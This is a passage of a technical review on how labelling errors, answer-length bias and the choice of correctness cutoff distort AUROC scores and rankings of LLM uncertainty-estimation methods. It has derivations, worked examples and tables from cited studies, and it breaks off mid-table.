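Santilli and colleagues derive this formula in an appendix, but it can be simplified. Write A as 0.5 + (A − 0.5). The four shares add up to 1, so the constant part is 0.5. The rest is (A − 0.5) multiplied by ab − (1 − a)(1 − b), which equals a + b − 1. Therefore

M = 0.5 + (A − 0.5)(a + b − 1)

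The factor a + b − 1 is 1 when every label is correct and 0 when the labels carry no information. It depends on the metric and the set of answers, but not on the uncertainty method, so it shrinks every method's lead over chance by the same proportion. A method with a higher true AUROC therefore has a higher measured AUROC in expectation, provided that a + b is greater than 1. Santilli and colleagues state this condition in the equivalent form ab > (1 − a)(1 − b). If a + b is below 1, the labels are worse than random and the expected ranking reverses.

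The result was already known from learning theory research on training models with corrupted labels. *Learning Only from Relevant Keywords and Unlabeled Documents* (2019) uses the same straight-line relation, but for the share of misranked pairs rather than correctly ranked ones. *On Symmetric Losses for Learning from Corrupted Labels* (2019) credits a 2015 paper with first showing that optimising AUC on corrupted labels leads to the same best model as optimising it on clean ones. That result also assumes that the errors are unrelated to the input within each true class.

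Santilli and colleagues call a and b the true positive rate (TPR) and true negative rate (TNR), which is easy to misread. TPR usually means the share of right answers that the metric accepts. They use it for the share of accepted answers that are right, which most researchers would call precision. The two values can differ greatly when a model gets most questions right.

The paper's description of independent errors as "noisy but unbiased" is correct only for the order of the methods, whose expected ranking matches the true one. The AUROC values are biased towards 0.5, as noted in the paper's appendix, and a larger sample doesn't remove this bias. A study with independent errors can therefore rank the methods fairly while understating how well all of them work.

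### Ten per cent of labels flipped

Suppose a metric mislabels a random 10% of the right answers and a random 10% of the wrong ones. With 500 of each, 450 of the 500 answers labelled right are right, and 450 of the 500 labelled wrong are wrong. Both a and b are 0.9, so the factor is 0.8. A method with a true AUROC of 0.80 has a measured AUROC of 0.74, and one with a true AUROC of 0.75 has a measured AUROC of 0.70. The gap between them narrows from 0.05 to 0.04.

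Ielanskyi and colleagues give a simpler formula for random flips with probability p:

M = A(1 − 2p) + p

With p = 0.1 this also gives 0.74 and 0.70. In *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth*, Amit, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026) derive the same result differently. They calculate that e random errors among N answers shift the AUROC by about (e/N) × |2A − 1|, and confirm this in simulations with error rates of 5%, 10% and 20%. Good methods lose the most AUROC, so with 10% errors a perfect method's measured AUROC falls to 0.90, while a chance-level method's stays at 0.50.

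Both formulas assume equal numbers of right and wrong answers. Suppose instead that 900 of the 1,000 answers are right, and that the metric rejects 90 of the right answers and accepts 10 of the 100 wrong ones. It accepts 820 answers in total, of which 810 are right, so a is 0.99. It rejects 180, of which only 90 are wrong, so b is 0.50. The factor drops to 0.49, and a true AUROC of 0.80 is measured as 0.65 instead of 0.74.

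The table repeats the calculation for other shares of right answers, always with 10% of each group flipped:

| Share of right answers | a | b | a + b − 1 | True 0.80 measures | True 0.75 measures | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.740 | 0.700 | 0.040 |
| 70% | 0.95 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.725 | 0.687 | 0.037 |
| 90% | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.646 | 0.622 | 0.024 |
| 96% | 1.00 | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.580 | 0.567 | 0.013 |

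The same happens when a model gets most questions wrong, with a and b swapped. Unequal classes are common. In Ielanskyi and colleagues' experiments, four of the five models tested on SQuAD answered more than 90% of the questions correctly, and the models' accuracy on a set of programming tasks ranged from 7% to 35%. Their formula would understate the effect of random errors in all of these cases.

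The usual error rates can be converted into the factor. Let s be the share of right answers that the metric accepts, t the share of wrong answers that it rejects, π the true share of right answers and q the share that the metric labels right. Then

a + b − 1 = (s + t − 1) × π(1 − π) / [q(1 − q)]

For the 90% row, the factor is 0.8 × 0.09 / 0.1476, or 0.49. A reader who put the usual TPR and TNR of 0.9 into Santilli and colleagues' formula would wrongly get a factor of 0.8 and an AUROC of 0.74. This mistake doesn't affect their condition for keeping the order, because a + b exceeds 1 exactly when s + t does.

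### When independent errors still change the order

The formula describes expected values, but a real study has a limited number of answers. Independent errors narrow the gap between two methods without reducing the sampling noise in proportion, so the weaker method scores higher by chance more often.

In a rough calculation, two methods with true AUROCs of 0.80 and 0.75 score 1,000 answers, 900 of them right. The calculation assumes that, among the right answers and among the wrong ones, each method's scores are normally distributed and independent of the other's. With perfect labels, the weaker method comes out ahead in about 7% of such studies. With 10% of the labels flipped, it does so in about 21%, though ten times as many answers would bring that below 1%. Real methods often flag the same answers as doubtful, which makes chance reversals rarer than in this calculation, but many published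 gaps are smaller than 0.05, which makes reversals more common.

Running more uncertainty methods on the same labels doesn't average out these chance errors, because once a study has saved its labels, every method is scored against the same errors. Ielanskyi and colleagues point out that random noise then acts like a distortion tied to particular answers, so it can affect some methods more than others. This matters for language-model judges, which may label the same answer differently when run again.

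Averaging over datasets can also reorder the methods, and collecting more data doesn't prevent this. The factor a + b − 1 varies between datasets, so independent errors shrink some gaps more than others. Suppose method 1 leads by 0.05 on a dataset where the model gets 90% of the questions right, and trails by 0.04 on one where it gets half of them right. With perfect labels, method 1 is ahead by 0.005 on average. With 10% random flips, its lead on the easy dataset shrinks to 0.024 and its deficit on the hard one to 0.032, so it now trails by 0.004 on average, even though the order within each dataset is unchanged. This can only happen to methods that are close overall and lead on different datasets, but readers can't check for it when a study publishes only an average over many datasets.

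Liu and colleagues tested the effect of noise on a ranking directly, in a simulation in *MCQA-Eval*. They started with a correctness score f between 0 and 1 for each answer and added normally distributed noise ε on the logit scale, where logit(f) = log(f / (1 − f)):

f̃ = sigmoid( logit(f) + ε ), with ε drawn from N(0, σ²)

The sigmoid function turns the result back into a number between 0 and 1. Liu and colleagues then compared the rankings of six uncertainty methods before and after adding the noise. The order changed, and they conclude that rankings can become unstable as the noise increases.

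This noise has no preferred direction and doesn't depend on the uncertainty methods. Liu and colleagues think their simulation probably underestimates the problem, because it leaves out systematic bias in favour of particular methods. The simulation supports the point about chance, that similar methods easily change places when the gaps between them are narrower. But it compares only one ranking before the noise with one after, so it can't show how often this happens or whether a larger dataset would restore the original order.

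The noise also isn't quite independent in the sense used in the derivation. With a cutoff of 0.5 and σ = 1, an answer that scores 0.6 has a 34% chance of changing its label, compared with about 0.2% for one that scores 0.95. The flips fall mostly on borderline answers. If a method is also less sure of borderline answers than of clearly right ones, the errors are related to its confidence scores even though the noise is symmetric, so some of the reordering could be systematic.

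In principle, a researcher could estimate a and b from a sample of human labels and use the formula to recover the true AUROC. Liu and colleagues are sceptical of such corrections, which they say need strong assumptions, extensive human evaluation, and repetition across judges and datasets. The correction would not change the ranking of methods on a single dataset, because it multiplies every method's margin over chance by the same number.

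### Errors that depend on the score

When errors depend on the uncertainty score, the four kinds of pairs and their shares stay the same, but the last column of the table changes. If the right answers that the metric labels wrong are mostly ones the method is unsure of, they will usually have higher uncertainty scores than the right answers it labels right. The chance for that kind of pair then rises above 0.5, and the method gets credit for separating two answers that are equally correct.

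Consider 500 right and 500 wrong answers, and a metric that never accepts a wrong answer but rejects 100 of the right ones. It labels 400 answers right and 600 wrong, so a is 1 and b is 0.83. Because there are no wrong answers among those labelled right, only two kinds of pairs remain:

M = b × P(accepted right answer ranks above a wrong one) + (1 − b) × P(accepted right answer ranks above a rejected right one)

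"Ranks above" means "has a lower uncertainty score than". Method 1 has a true AUROC of 0.80, and the metric's labelling errors are independent of Method 1's scores. Method 2 has a true AUROC of 0.75 in every row below, but the degree to which the metric's errors depend on Method 2's scores varies by row.

| Method | Rejected right answers against wrong ones | Accepted right answers against wrong ones | Accepted right answers against rejected right ones | Measured AUROC |
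|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, independent errors | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.750 |
| 2, independent errors | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.708 |
| 2, mild dependence | 0.65 | 0.775 | 0.65 | 0.754 |
| 2, strong dependence | 0.55 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.800 |

The metric makes 100 mistakes in every row. With independent errors, method 1 stays ahead. Mild dependence puts method 2 narrowly in front, and with strong dependence each method's measured score equals the other's true score.

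The metric labels as wrong the right answers that method 2 gives low confidence scores. This improves method 2's results in two ways. The answers still labelled right are easier to separate from the wrong ones, and the low scores on the mislabelled answers count as successes.

More data doesn't help, because more questions bring more errors of the same kind. With a million answers, the measured scores would settle at 0.750 and 0.800, with very narrow confidence intervals. The gap would be highly statistically significant even though the order is wrong, because a significance test only checks whether the gap could be due to chance.

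Labelling errors can also lower a method's score. If the metric mostly rejects right answers that the method is sure of, the method is penalised for ranking those answers correctly. Santilli and colleagues say that a study overestimates the true AUROC if the metric is more likely to mistakenly accept answers when the method is confident, and underestimates it in the opposite case.

The first part of that statement is slightly too strong. Their inequalities show that favourable errors raise M above its value with independent errors, which is already lower than A. In the example, if method 2 had even milder dependence, its measured AUROC would be between 0.708 and 0.750. It would gain on method 1 and still look worse than it is. A measured AUROC below the true one therefore doesn't show that the errors were harmless or that they favoured neither method. The ranking depends on whether the errors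 help one method more than another.

### The decomposition by Ielanskyi and colleagues

Ielanskyi and colleagues describe dependent errors with a formula that separates the answers with correct labels from those with wrong labels. Written with a and b, it is

M = ab × A_correct − (1 − a)(1 − b) × A_flipped + 0.5[(1 − a) + (1 − b)]

A_correct is the method's true AUROC among answers the metric labelled correctly, and A_flipped is its true AUROC among those it labelled incorrectly. If the two are equal, the formula reduces to the one for independent errors. If they differ, the method gains or loses depending on how many labels are wrong and how far apart the two AUROCs are. Since this difference varies between methods, labelling errors can change the methods' order.

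The formula captures only part of the effect. To derive it, Ielanskyi and colleagues assign 0.5 "by symmetry" to pairs of two right answers and pairs of two wrong answers. This is correct if the metric's errors are spread evenly within each group. When the errors are dependent, a right answer that the metric rejects is not a typical right answer, so the symmetry no longer holds.

In the example above, this assumption hides the reversal. No wrong answer has the label "right", so the term with A_flipped disappears. For method 2 with strong dependence, the formula gives 0.83 × 0.80 + 0.5 × 0.17, which is 0.750 instead of the correct 0.800. Method 1 also gets 0.750, so the two methods appear to tie. The full formula keeps a separate probability for each of the four kinds of pairs, as Santilli and colleagues do before they assume independence.

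Ielanskyi and colleagues tested their formula on synthetic random data with true AUROCs of 0.6, 0.75 and 0.9 and error rates of 10%, 20% and 30%. They found no practical bias at around 1,000 answers. If the wrong labels in that data were placed at random, the mixed pairs would average 0.5, so the test couldn't have revealed the problem.

### How few errors are enough

Amit and colleagues also calculated that, in the worst case, e labelling errors among N answers can shift a method's AUROC by up to about 2e/N, however good the method is, if equal numbers of answers are right and wrong. When 10% of the labels are wrong, this limit is 0.20, whereas random errors at the same rate shift a true AUROC of 0.80 by an average of 0.06.

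In the worst case, labelling errors affect a ranking more than a single score, because the same error can lower one method's score and raise another's. Suppose that 13 of the 500 right answers receive the highest confidence from method 1 and the lowest from method 2. If the metric marks these 13 as wrong and labels the other 987 answers correctly, method 1 falls from 0.80 to 0.775 and method 2 rises from 0.75 to 0.776. An error rate of 1.3% is therefore enough to reverse a gap of 0.05, while 100 random errors would preserve the order in expectation.

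No real metric is likely to pick out answers so precisely, but the comparison shows why a metric's overall accuracy is a poor guide to whether it can rank methods fairly. A metric that agrees with people 98% of the time could in principle rank methods less fairly than one that agrees 90% of the time, if the first metric's errors correlate with the uncertainty scores but the second's don't.

In most setups, neither the uncertainty method nor the metric uses the other's output. Santilli and colleagues therefore argue that any dependence between them must come from something in the question or answer that influences both. They give the example of rare words. An unusual but correct wording can lower the model's confidence in its tokens, and it also shares fewer words with the reference, so an overlap metric is more likely to label it incorrect. Answer length is the best-documented shared cause.

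### What the published scores suggest

If two metrics made only independent errors, each would multiply every method's lead over chance by its own fixed factor. The ratio of a method's lead under one metric to its lead under the other would then be the same for all methods, apart from sampling noise.

The scores that Janiak and colleagues published for Mistral on NQ-Open fail this test. Perplexity's lead over chance is 4.2 times as large under ROUGE-L as under the judge. The ratio is 2.4 for eRank and 1.5 for semantic entropy. With 3,610 answers, sampling noise in each AUROC should be only about 0.01, too little to explain these differences. At least one of the two metrics must therefore make errors that depend on the uncertainty scores.

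The size of the scores suggests that ROUGE-L's errors follow the uncertainty scores. In the human check of 200 answers, ROUGE-L had an a of 0.91 and a b of 0.40, for a factor of 0.31, while the judge's factor was 0.71. That sample contained extra disagreements, so the exact values don't carry over to the full dataset. But if ROUGE-L's labels are less reliable and its errors are independent, its AUROCs should be closer to 0.5 than the judge's. All six are further away, which independent errors can't cause but errors that follow the uncertainty scores can.

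Santilli and colleagues apply similar reasoning to their own results. The three metrics closest to the human raters rank the methods similarly, as one would expect if their errors were small and mostly independent. The other metrics change the rankings substantially, which doesn't fit that pattern. The similar rankings are weaker evidence than the large changes, however, because metrics with the same dependent errors would also agree with each other.

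## Why does answer length favour some methods under some metrics?

Answer length can affect both an uncertainty score and a quality metric's errors, which makes the errors correlated with the score. Sequence probability gives longer answers higher uncertainty scores, and ROUGE-L F1 marks many correct longer answers wrong. Under ROUGE-L, sequence probability therefore looks better at detecting wrong answers than it is, while an uncertainty score that falls with length looks worse than it is.

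### Two right answers to one question

*The Illusion of Progress* gives a typical case. The question is when *Pride and Prejudice* was written, the reference is "1813", and the model answers "Pride and Prejudice was written by Jane Austen and published in 1813." "In 1813" would be an equally good answer.

Suppose the model gives the year a probability of 0.3 in both answers and every other word 0.98, with one token per word. The sequence probability is 0.29 for the short answer and 0.24 for the long one, so the long answer looks less certain. Under perplexity the long answer looks more certain, with a score of 1.13 against 1.84 for the short one, because perplexity averages over all the words and eleven of the twelve in the long answer have a high probability.

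Answer length also affects some sampling methods. Santilli and colleagues point out that naive entropy and semantic entropy both use sequence probabilities, which depend on length unless researchers first divide by it.

With n words in the answer, k in the reference and m in the longest sequence they share, the ROUGE-L scores are

precision = m / n, recall = m / k and F1 = 2m / (n + k)

The table adds a third answer that lists several years.

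| Answer | Words | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In 1813 | 2 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| Pride and Prejudice was written by Jane Austen and published in 1813 | 12 | 0.08 | 1.00 | 0.15 |
| 1811, 1812, 1813 or 1814 | 5 | 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.33 |

With the cutoff of 0.3 that Janiak and colleagues used, the full sentence fails and the list of guesses passes.

An answer of n words that contains all k words of the reference has an F1 of 2k / (n + k), so it passes a cutoff t only if n ≤ k × (2/t − 1). At t = 0.3, a right answer passes only if it has at most five words when the reference has one, or eleven when the reference has two. Janiak and colleagues observed that answers of more than 100 tokens always scored below 0.3. By this formula, a 100-word answer could pass only if the reference had at least 18 words.

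Length changes the labels of wrong answers too. In another of their examples, the reference is "24 episodes" and the wrong answer is "23 episodes", which shares one of its two words with the reference and passes with an F1 of 0.50. If the model had written "The fourteenth season has 23 episodes", the same mistake would have scored 0.25 and failed.

Both kinds of error raise the measured performance of sequence probability. ROUGE-L marks the short answer about the novel right and the long one wrong, though both are right. This raises the score of sequence probability, which ranks the short answer as more certain, and lowers the score of perplexity, which ranks the long one as more certain.

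The formula for recall doesn't contain n, so extra words can't lower it, but they can raise it because each one is another chance to match the reference. A model can therefore get high recall by listing many answers, as in the last row of the table, a weakness that Santilli and colleagues acknowledge. Because a wrong answer can gain recall by getting longer, their description of recall as independent of answer length is true only once an answer contains the whole reference.

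### How closely the scores follow length

Janiak and colleagues measured the Pearson correlation between each uncertainty score and answer length:

| Method | Llama | Mistral |
|---|---|---|
| EigenScore | 0.83 | 0.89 |
| eRank | 0.76 | 0.80 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.44 | 0.63 |
| Perplexity | 0.84 | −0.42 |
| Length-normalised entropy | 0.31 | −0.75 |
| LogDet | −0.19 | 0.31 |

EigenScore's formula has no term for length. One possible reason for its high correlation with length is that long samples rarely end in the same words, so the hidden states of their last tokens differ even when the answers agree.

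Santilli and colleagues calculated Spearman correlations with answer length, in both tokens and characters, and also found clear correlations for several methods, some positive and some negative. They then plotted metric scores against length for answers on which all their human raters agreed. ROUGE-L F1 favoured short answers, which made it hard to place a cutoff, whereas AlignScore separated right from wrong answers at every length.

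Dividing by length doesn't reliably remove the link. Vashurin, Goloburda and colleagues (2025), in *UNCERTAINTY-LINE*, fitted straight lines to uncertainty scores and to quality scores against answer length, with the values normalised. These are the slopes for Llama 3.1 8B on German–English translation, one-sentence news summaries (XSum) and school mathematics problems (GSM8K):

| Task | Sequence probability | Perplexity | Mean token entropy | Quality metric |
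|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | 0.445 | −0.076 | −0.113 | −0.027 (COMET) |
| Summaries | 0.142 | −0.261 | −0.283 | 0.062 (AlignScore) |
| Mathematics | 0.418 | −0.109 | −0.098 | −0.277 (accuracy) |

Uncertainty rises with answer length on all three tasks when measured by sequence probability, but falls when measured by the two averaged scores, as in the example of the novel.

Perplexity's correlation of 0.84 on Llama's short answers suggests the opposite. Easy words may dilute the average, but a model may also write more when it doesn't know the answer. Which effect is stronger could depend on the model, the task and the prompt.

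Mistral's negative correlations seem inconsistent with the published AUROC scores. Perplexity falls as Mistral's answers get longer, and most long answers fail under ROUGE-L, so high perplexity should be a poor sign of a ROUGE-L error. Yet perplexity scores 0.852 on NQ-Open. None of the paper's 216 single-dataset AUROC scores is below 0.5, although twelve are within 0.02 of it. Janiak and colleagues most likely reversed the direction of any score that did worse than chance. If so, perplexity would score 0.148 on NQ-Open in its usual direction, and its third place under ROUGE-L would depend on knowing the labels in advance.

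The results for eRank fit this explanation. Janiak and colleagues expected a low eRank to indicate a false answer, but eRank rises with answer length, and longer answers are also more likely to be scored as incorrect under ROUGE-L.

### Repeating the same sentences

To isolate the effect of length, Janiak and colleagues duplicated sentences in Mistral's answers, which made the answers longer without adding any facts. The AUROC under ROUGE-L rose on all three datasets:

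| Dataset | Original | One repetition | Two | Four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NQ-Open | 0.852 | 0.935 | 0.955 | 0.964 |
| SQuAD | 0.842 | 0.894 | 0.909 | 0.948 |
| TriviaQA | 0.843 | 0.901 | 0.907 | 0.919 |

The F1 formula may explain this. If the researchers repeated every answer in full, four repetitions would give five copies. An answer that exactly matched a k-word reference would then have an F1 of 2k / (5k + k), or 0.33, and still pass the cutoff of 0.3. With a one-word reference, a right answer of two words would drop to 0.18 and fail. Only answers that match the reference almost word for word would still count as right, and these are easy to separate from the rest.

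Janiak and colleagues don't name the uncertainty method. The starting values for NQ-Open and TriviaQA match those of perplexity without examples in the prompt, but the starting value for SQuAD is 0.842, while perplexity scored 0.516. It is also unclear whether they recalculated the uncertainty scores on the longer text. Repeated text is easy for a model to predict, so new scores could account for part of the increase. The experiment still shows that AUROC under ROUGE-L can rise by more than 0.1 when the answers contain no new information.

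### Length as a baseline

If a metric's errors correlate with answer length, length alone should look like a good uncertainty method. Janiak and colleagues tested two length measures as uncertainty methods, the length of the answer and the average length of the ten sampled answers. The table gives AUROC averages over their three datasets.

| Model and prompt | Answer length, ROUGE-L | Answer length, judge | Mean sample length, judge | Semantic entropy, judge |
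|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, no examples | 0.790 | 0.643 | 0.680 | 0.760 |
| Llama, five examples | 0.692 | 0.671 | 0.721 | 0.773 |
| Mistral, no examples | 0.908 | 0.644 | 0.645 | 0.712 |
| Mistral, five examples | 0.865 | 0.693 | 0.713 | 0.732 |

When the prompt contains no examples, a length baseline beats all six uncertainty methods under ROUGE-L for both models and all three datasets. On Mistral's NQ-Open answers, the baseline scores 0.934 under ROUGE-L, just ahead of eRank's 0.925, but only 0.634 under the judge.

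Length still does better than chance under the judge. With five examples in the prompt, mean sample length scores 0.713 for Mistral, close to semantic entropy's 0.732, and on SQuAD it scores slightly higher than semantic entropy, 0.705 to 0.698. But Santilli and colleagues found that length came last under both AlignScore and their prompted judge.

The two results conflict less than they seem to. Santilli and colleagues used the length of the answer itself, so the closer comparison for Mistral is 0.693, not 0.713. Whether length ranks last also depends on the other methods in the comparison. Janiak and colleagues include LogDet, which is often near chance, whereas Santilli and colleagues include probes trained to predict correctness. A baseline with an AUROC of 0.65 could be in the middle of one ranking and at the bottom of the other.

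The prompts probably matter as well. Adding five short examples lowers the AUROC of answer length under ROUGE-L in all six combinations of model and dataset, but raises it under the judge in five. When the prompt fixes the format, a long answer may more often mean that the model didn't know the short one. Santilli and colleagues asked for a complete sentence, so much of the length of the answers may have come from restating the question. Neither group tried the other's prompt, so this explanation is a plausible guess.

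Refusals could also help the length baseline, because a refusal is usually a full sentence and Janiak and colleagues counted it as wrong. With examples in the prompt, refusals make up about 27% of Llama's wrong answers on NQ-Open and SQuAD. For Mistral the share is only 1% to 7%, depending on the dataset, yet length works better for Mistral.

Both groups tested the same version of Mistral-7B, so different models can't be the whole explanation. But Santilli and colleagues averaged its results with those of three other models, which could hide a good result for length on Mistral-7B.

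### When longer answers really are worse

Length may also predict real errors. Janiak and colleagues suggest that a model adds detail to keep a false answer coherent, and that one mistake leads to others. Ielanskyi and colleagues found that length often ranked in the top three when judges scored the answers, which is consistent with a real link between length and errors.

Human labels give a better test because they don't depend on word overlap. In *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?*, Agnimo, Korba and colleagues (2026) compared 46 uncertainty methods with a token count. One of their datasets, RAGTruth, contains summaries and other texts that models wrote from supplied documents, and human annotators marked every unsupported passage. For Llama 2 13B, 27% of the shortest fifth of responses contained an unsupported passage, compared with 85% of the longest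 fifth. Token count had an AUROC of 0.75 for this model, higher than that of any uncertainty method.

Longer responses are counted as errors more often partly because of how an error is defined. A response counts as bad if it contains even one unsupported passage, and a longer response has more passages that could be unsupported. If each sentence had an independent 10% chance of being unsupported, 27% of three-sentence responses would be bad, compared with 85% of eighteen-sentence responses.

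Answer length is more useful on some tasks than others. In Agnimo and colleagues' study, token count had an average AUROC of 0.69 on RAGTruth, 0.61 on short factual questions and 0.49 on long encyclopedic answers. They excluded refusals from the short questions, so refusals can't explain the 0.61. Sequence probability reached 0.71 on the same questions. *HalluCXR* (2026), a study of models that interpret chest X-rays, found an AUROC of 0.782 for length overall but 0.449 on targeted questions, where answer lengths hardly varied.

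*Beyond Binary Detection* (2026) analyses financial question-answering data in which false answers average 76.5 words and faithful ones 35.0. Each false answer is paired with a faithful one to the same question from the same source text, so harder questions can't explain the difference. It may come from how the dataset's creators produced the two versions.

Comparing answers of similar length shows what information a method provides beyond length. Agnimo and colleagues divided the RAGTruth responses into fifths by length. Sequence probability and claim-conditioned probability kept AUROCs of 0.64 to 0.75 in every fifth for Mistral, but dropped to around chance or below for both Llama 2 models. The AUROC of token count also dropped close to chance within each fifth, as expected, because the grouping removes most of the variation in length.

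*The First Token Knows* (Gabriel and Wang, 2026) uses a confidence score based only on the probabilities for the first meaningful token of a short answer, so length can't enter the calculation directly. The score still had correlations of −0.11 to −0.25 with answer length. Gabriel and Wang then removed the linear effect of correctness, as labelled by a judge, from both the score and answer length. On PopQA, a set of factual questions, the correlations shrank to between −0.02 and −0.04, so most of the link there came from wrong answers being longer. On TriviaQA, a correlation of about −0.18 remained for Llama and Mistral, which could reflect a true length effect or mistakes in the judge's labels.

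### Removing the length effect

Because some of the link is real, removing all of it would discard useful information. The *UNCERTAINTY-LINE* correction first predicts each uncertainty score u from the answer length L and subtracts the prediction:

u′ = u − (αL + β)

If quality also depends on length, the method fits a second line to the quality scores and subtracts that too:

u′ = u − (αL + β) − (δL + γ)

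If longer answers are worse, δ is negative, and subtracting the second line raises their uncertainty, but only by as much as their lower quality justifies.

The correction can change a ranking while the labels stay the same. For Llama's Finnish–English translations, scored with COMET, it raised the PRR of sequence probability from 0.19 to 0.47. This moved sequence probability from below lexical similarity, which stayed at 0.37, to above it.

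Vashurin and colleagues use the second formula for summaries and mathematics, where δ comes from a quality metric. If that metric wrongly rejects long answers, the correction copies this bias into the uncertainty score. Fitting the second line to ROUGE-L labels in question answering would therefore be risky.

Changing the metric doesn't necessarily remove the effect of length. In *Actionable Hallucination Detection* (2026), a language-model judge's errors had a correlation of 0.17 with text length, though this was much weaker than EigenScore's link to length.

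### Other possible shared biases

Besides length and rare words, Santilli and colleagues name vocabulary and writing style as biases that confidence methods and quality metrics might share, particularly when a study tests verbalised confidence against a language-model judge. A confident tone might raise the stated confidence and also make the judge more lenient. They tested the effect of length on both the confidence scores and the quality metrics, but left these other possible biases as hypotheses.

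They also warn against using the same language model in both the uncertainty method and the judge, because the two could then make the same mistakes. The inflated detector scores in *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* are consistent with a broader version of this concern, but that comparison doesn't show which feature of the answers caused the shared errors.

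## How much depends on the cutoff between right and wrong?

Moving the cutoff can change how the uncertainty methods rank, even when the quality metric stays the same. The effect is largest when many answers get middling scores, as full-sentence answers often do under ROUGE-L. It is small when most answers either match the reference or share nothing with it. Some performance measures don't need a cutoff, but the metric's biases still affect them.

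### Which pairs count

Because AUROC needs right-or-wrong labels, a study that applies a cutoff t to a continuous quality score q measures

AUROC(t) = P( gᵢ < gⱼ | qᵢ ≥ t, qⱼ < t )

Two answers form a pair only if the cutoff separates their scores. Answers that score 0.6 and 0.4 form a pair at a cutoff of 0.5 but not at 0.3, where both count as right. With ROUGE-L, a cutoff near 0 tests whether a method can separate answers that share nothing with the reference from all the others, while a cutoff near 1 tests whether it can pick out near-verbatim matches. A method can do well on one test and badly on the other.

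Researchers have used a wide range of cutoffs. The table draws mainly on a list compiled by Santilli and colleagues.

| Quality metric | Cutoffs in published studies |
|---|---|
| ROUGE-L F1 | 0.3, 0.5, or a range from 0.1 to 1.0 |
| ROUGE-1 F1 | 0.1 to 1.0 |
| SQuAD F1 | 0.3 |
| SentenceBERT | 0.9 |
| AlignScore | 0.5 |

Kuhn and colleagues used a cutoff of 0.3 for their main ROUGE-L results. In *Semantically Diverse Language Generation for Uncertainty Estimation in Language Models*, Aichberger, Schweighofer and colleagues (2024) tried ten cutoffs for each of three metrics. One of their datasets, TruthfulQA, supplies false reference answers as well as true ones. For this dataset, they subtracted an answer's highest score against a false reference from its highest score against a true one, and applied the cutoff to the difference. A cutoff of 0.5 is therefore stricter on TruthfulQA than on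 the other datasets.

A judge that labels each answer only "correct" or "incorrect" needs no cutoff. *From Entropy to Calibrated Uncertainty* (2026) gets such labels from GPT-4o-mini. Other judges give ratings, which again require a cutoff if a study is to compute an AUROC from them. In *Uncertainty in Language Models*, for example, Huang, Li and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-3.5 to rate each answer's consistency with the reference from 0 to 100.

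### One right answer, three cutoffs

Suppose a model is asked for the capital of Australia and answers "The capital of Australia is Canberra." The reference answer is "Canberra", so one of the model's six words matches, and ROUGE-L F1 is 2 × 1 / (6 + 1), or 0.29. The answer counts as right at a cutoff of 0.1 but wrong at 0.3 and 0.5.

The table adds two shorter answers to this question and two wrong answers to another, who wrote *On Liberty*.

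| Reference | Answer | In fact | F1 | Cutoff 0.1 | Cutoff 0.3 | Cutoff 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra | Canberra | Right | 1.00 | Right | Right | Right |
| Canberra | It is Canberra | Right | 0.50 | Right | Right | Right |
| Canberra | The capital of Australia is Canberra | Right | 0.29 | Right | Wrong | Wrong |
| John Stuart Mill | John Locke | Wrong | 0.40 | Right | Right | Wrong |
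| John Stuart Mill | John Locke wrote it | Wrong | 0.29 | Right | Wrong | Wrong |

No cutoff labels all five answers correctly. The right sentence about Canberra and the wrong sentence about Locke have the same score, and the shorter wrong answer scores higher than both. A low cutoff works well for one-word references, because a wrong answer usually scores 0. With longer references, it accepts wrong answers that share a first name or a year with the reference.

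Even the choice between "at least 0.5" and "more than 0.5" can change whether an answer counts as correct. "It is Canberra" scores exactly 0.5, so it is correct only under the first rule. Such ties are common when references are short, because every three-word answer that contains a one-word reference gets this score.

### How far the rankings move

In *MCQA-Eval*, Liu and colleagues changed only the cutoff in an existing comparison of black-box methods. The answers came from LLaMA2-13B on CoQA, and the original researchers had set the cutoff to 0.7 by hand. The eccentricity method turns the similarities between sampled answers into coordinates and measures how far an answer lies from the centre. The version that uses contradiction scores from an inference model ranked at the top or bottom, depending on the cutoff.

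Liu and colleagues also published full rankings for QASC, a set of science questions, with GPT-4o-mini scoring the answers. They ranked black-box and white-box methods separately:

| Method | Cutoff 0.5 | Cutoff 0.7 | Cutoff 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Black-box** | | | |
| Degree matrix, contradiction | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Degree matrix, entailment | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Eccentricity, entailment | 3 | 4 | 1 |
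| Eccentricity, contradiction | 4 | 3 | 6 |
| Degree matrix, word overlap | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| Eccentricity, word overlap | 6 | 6 | 5 |
| **White-box** | | | |
| TokenSAR | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Perplexity | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Sequence probability | 3 | 5 | 1 |
| CSL | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| CSL-Next | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| P(True) | 6 | 6 | 6 |

When the cutoff rises from 0.5 to 0.7, only 3 of the 30 pairs of methods within the two groups change order. When it rises from 0.7 to 0.9, 10 pairs do, and each group has a new top-ranked method. Sequence probability ranks third at 0.5, fifth at 0.7 and first at 0.9, so a researcher who had tried only the first two cutoffs would have expected it to do even worse at 0.9. Liu and colleagues report only ranks here, so some of these reversals may be between nearly tied methods.

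Huang and colleagues found a similar pattern for GPT-3.5's answers to TriviaQA, labelled with ROUGE-L. Sequence probability did worse than the other methods at cutoffs below 0.2 but was the best at cutoffs above 0.8. This could be because sequence probability favours short answers, and at a cutoff of 0.8, an answer that contains the whole reference counts as right only if it is at most one and a half times as long as the reference.

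On TriviaQA, most of GPT-3.5's ROUGE-L scores were close to 0 or 1. Huang and colleagues also had the model write titles for COVID-19 papers from their abstracts, with the real titles as references. The scores on this task were more spread out, so changing the cutoff relabelled more answers and affected the results more.

Kuhn and colleagues' results show how little the cutoff can matter when answers are short. They compared semantic entropy with length-normalised entropy under several criteria, using answers from a 30-billion-parameter model:

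| Dataset | Criterion | Answers labelled right | Semantic entropy | Normalised entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | ROUGE-L above 0.3 | 50.6% | 0.828 | 0.802 |
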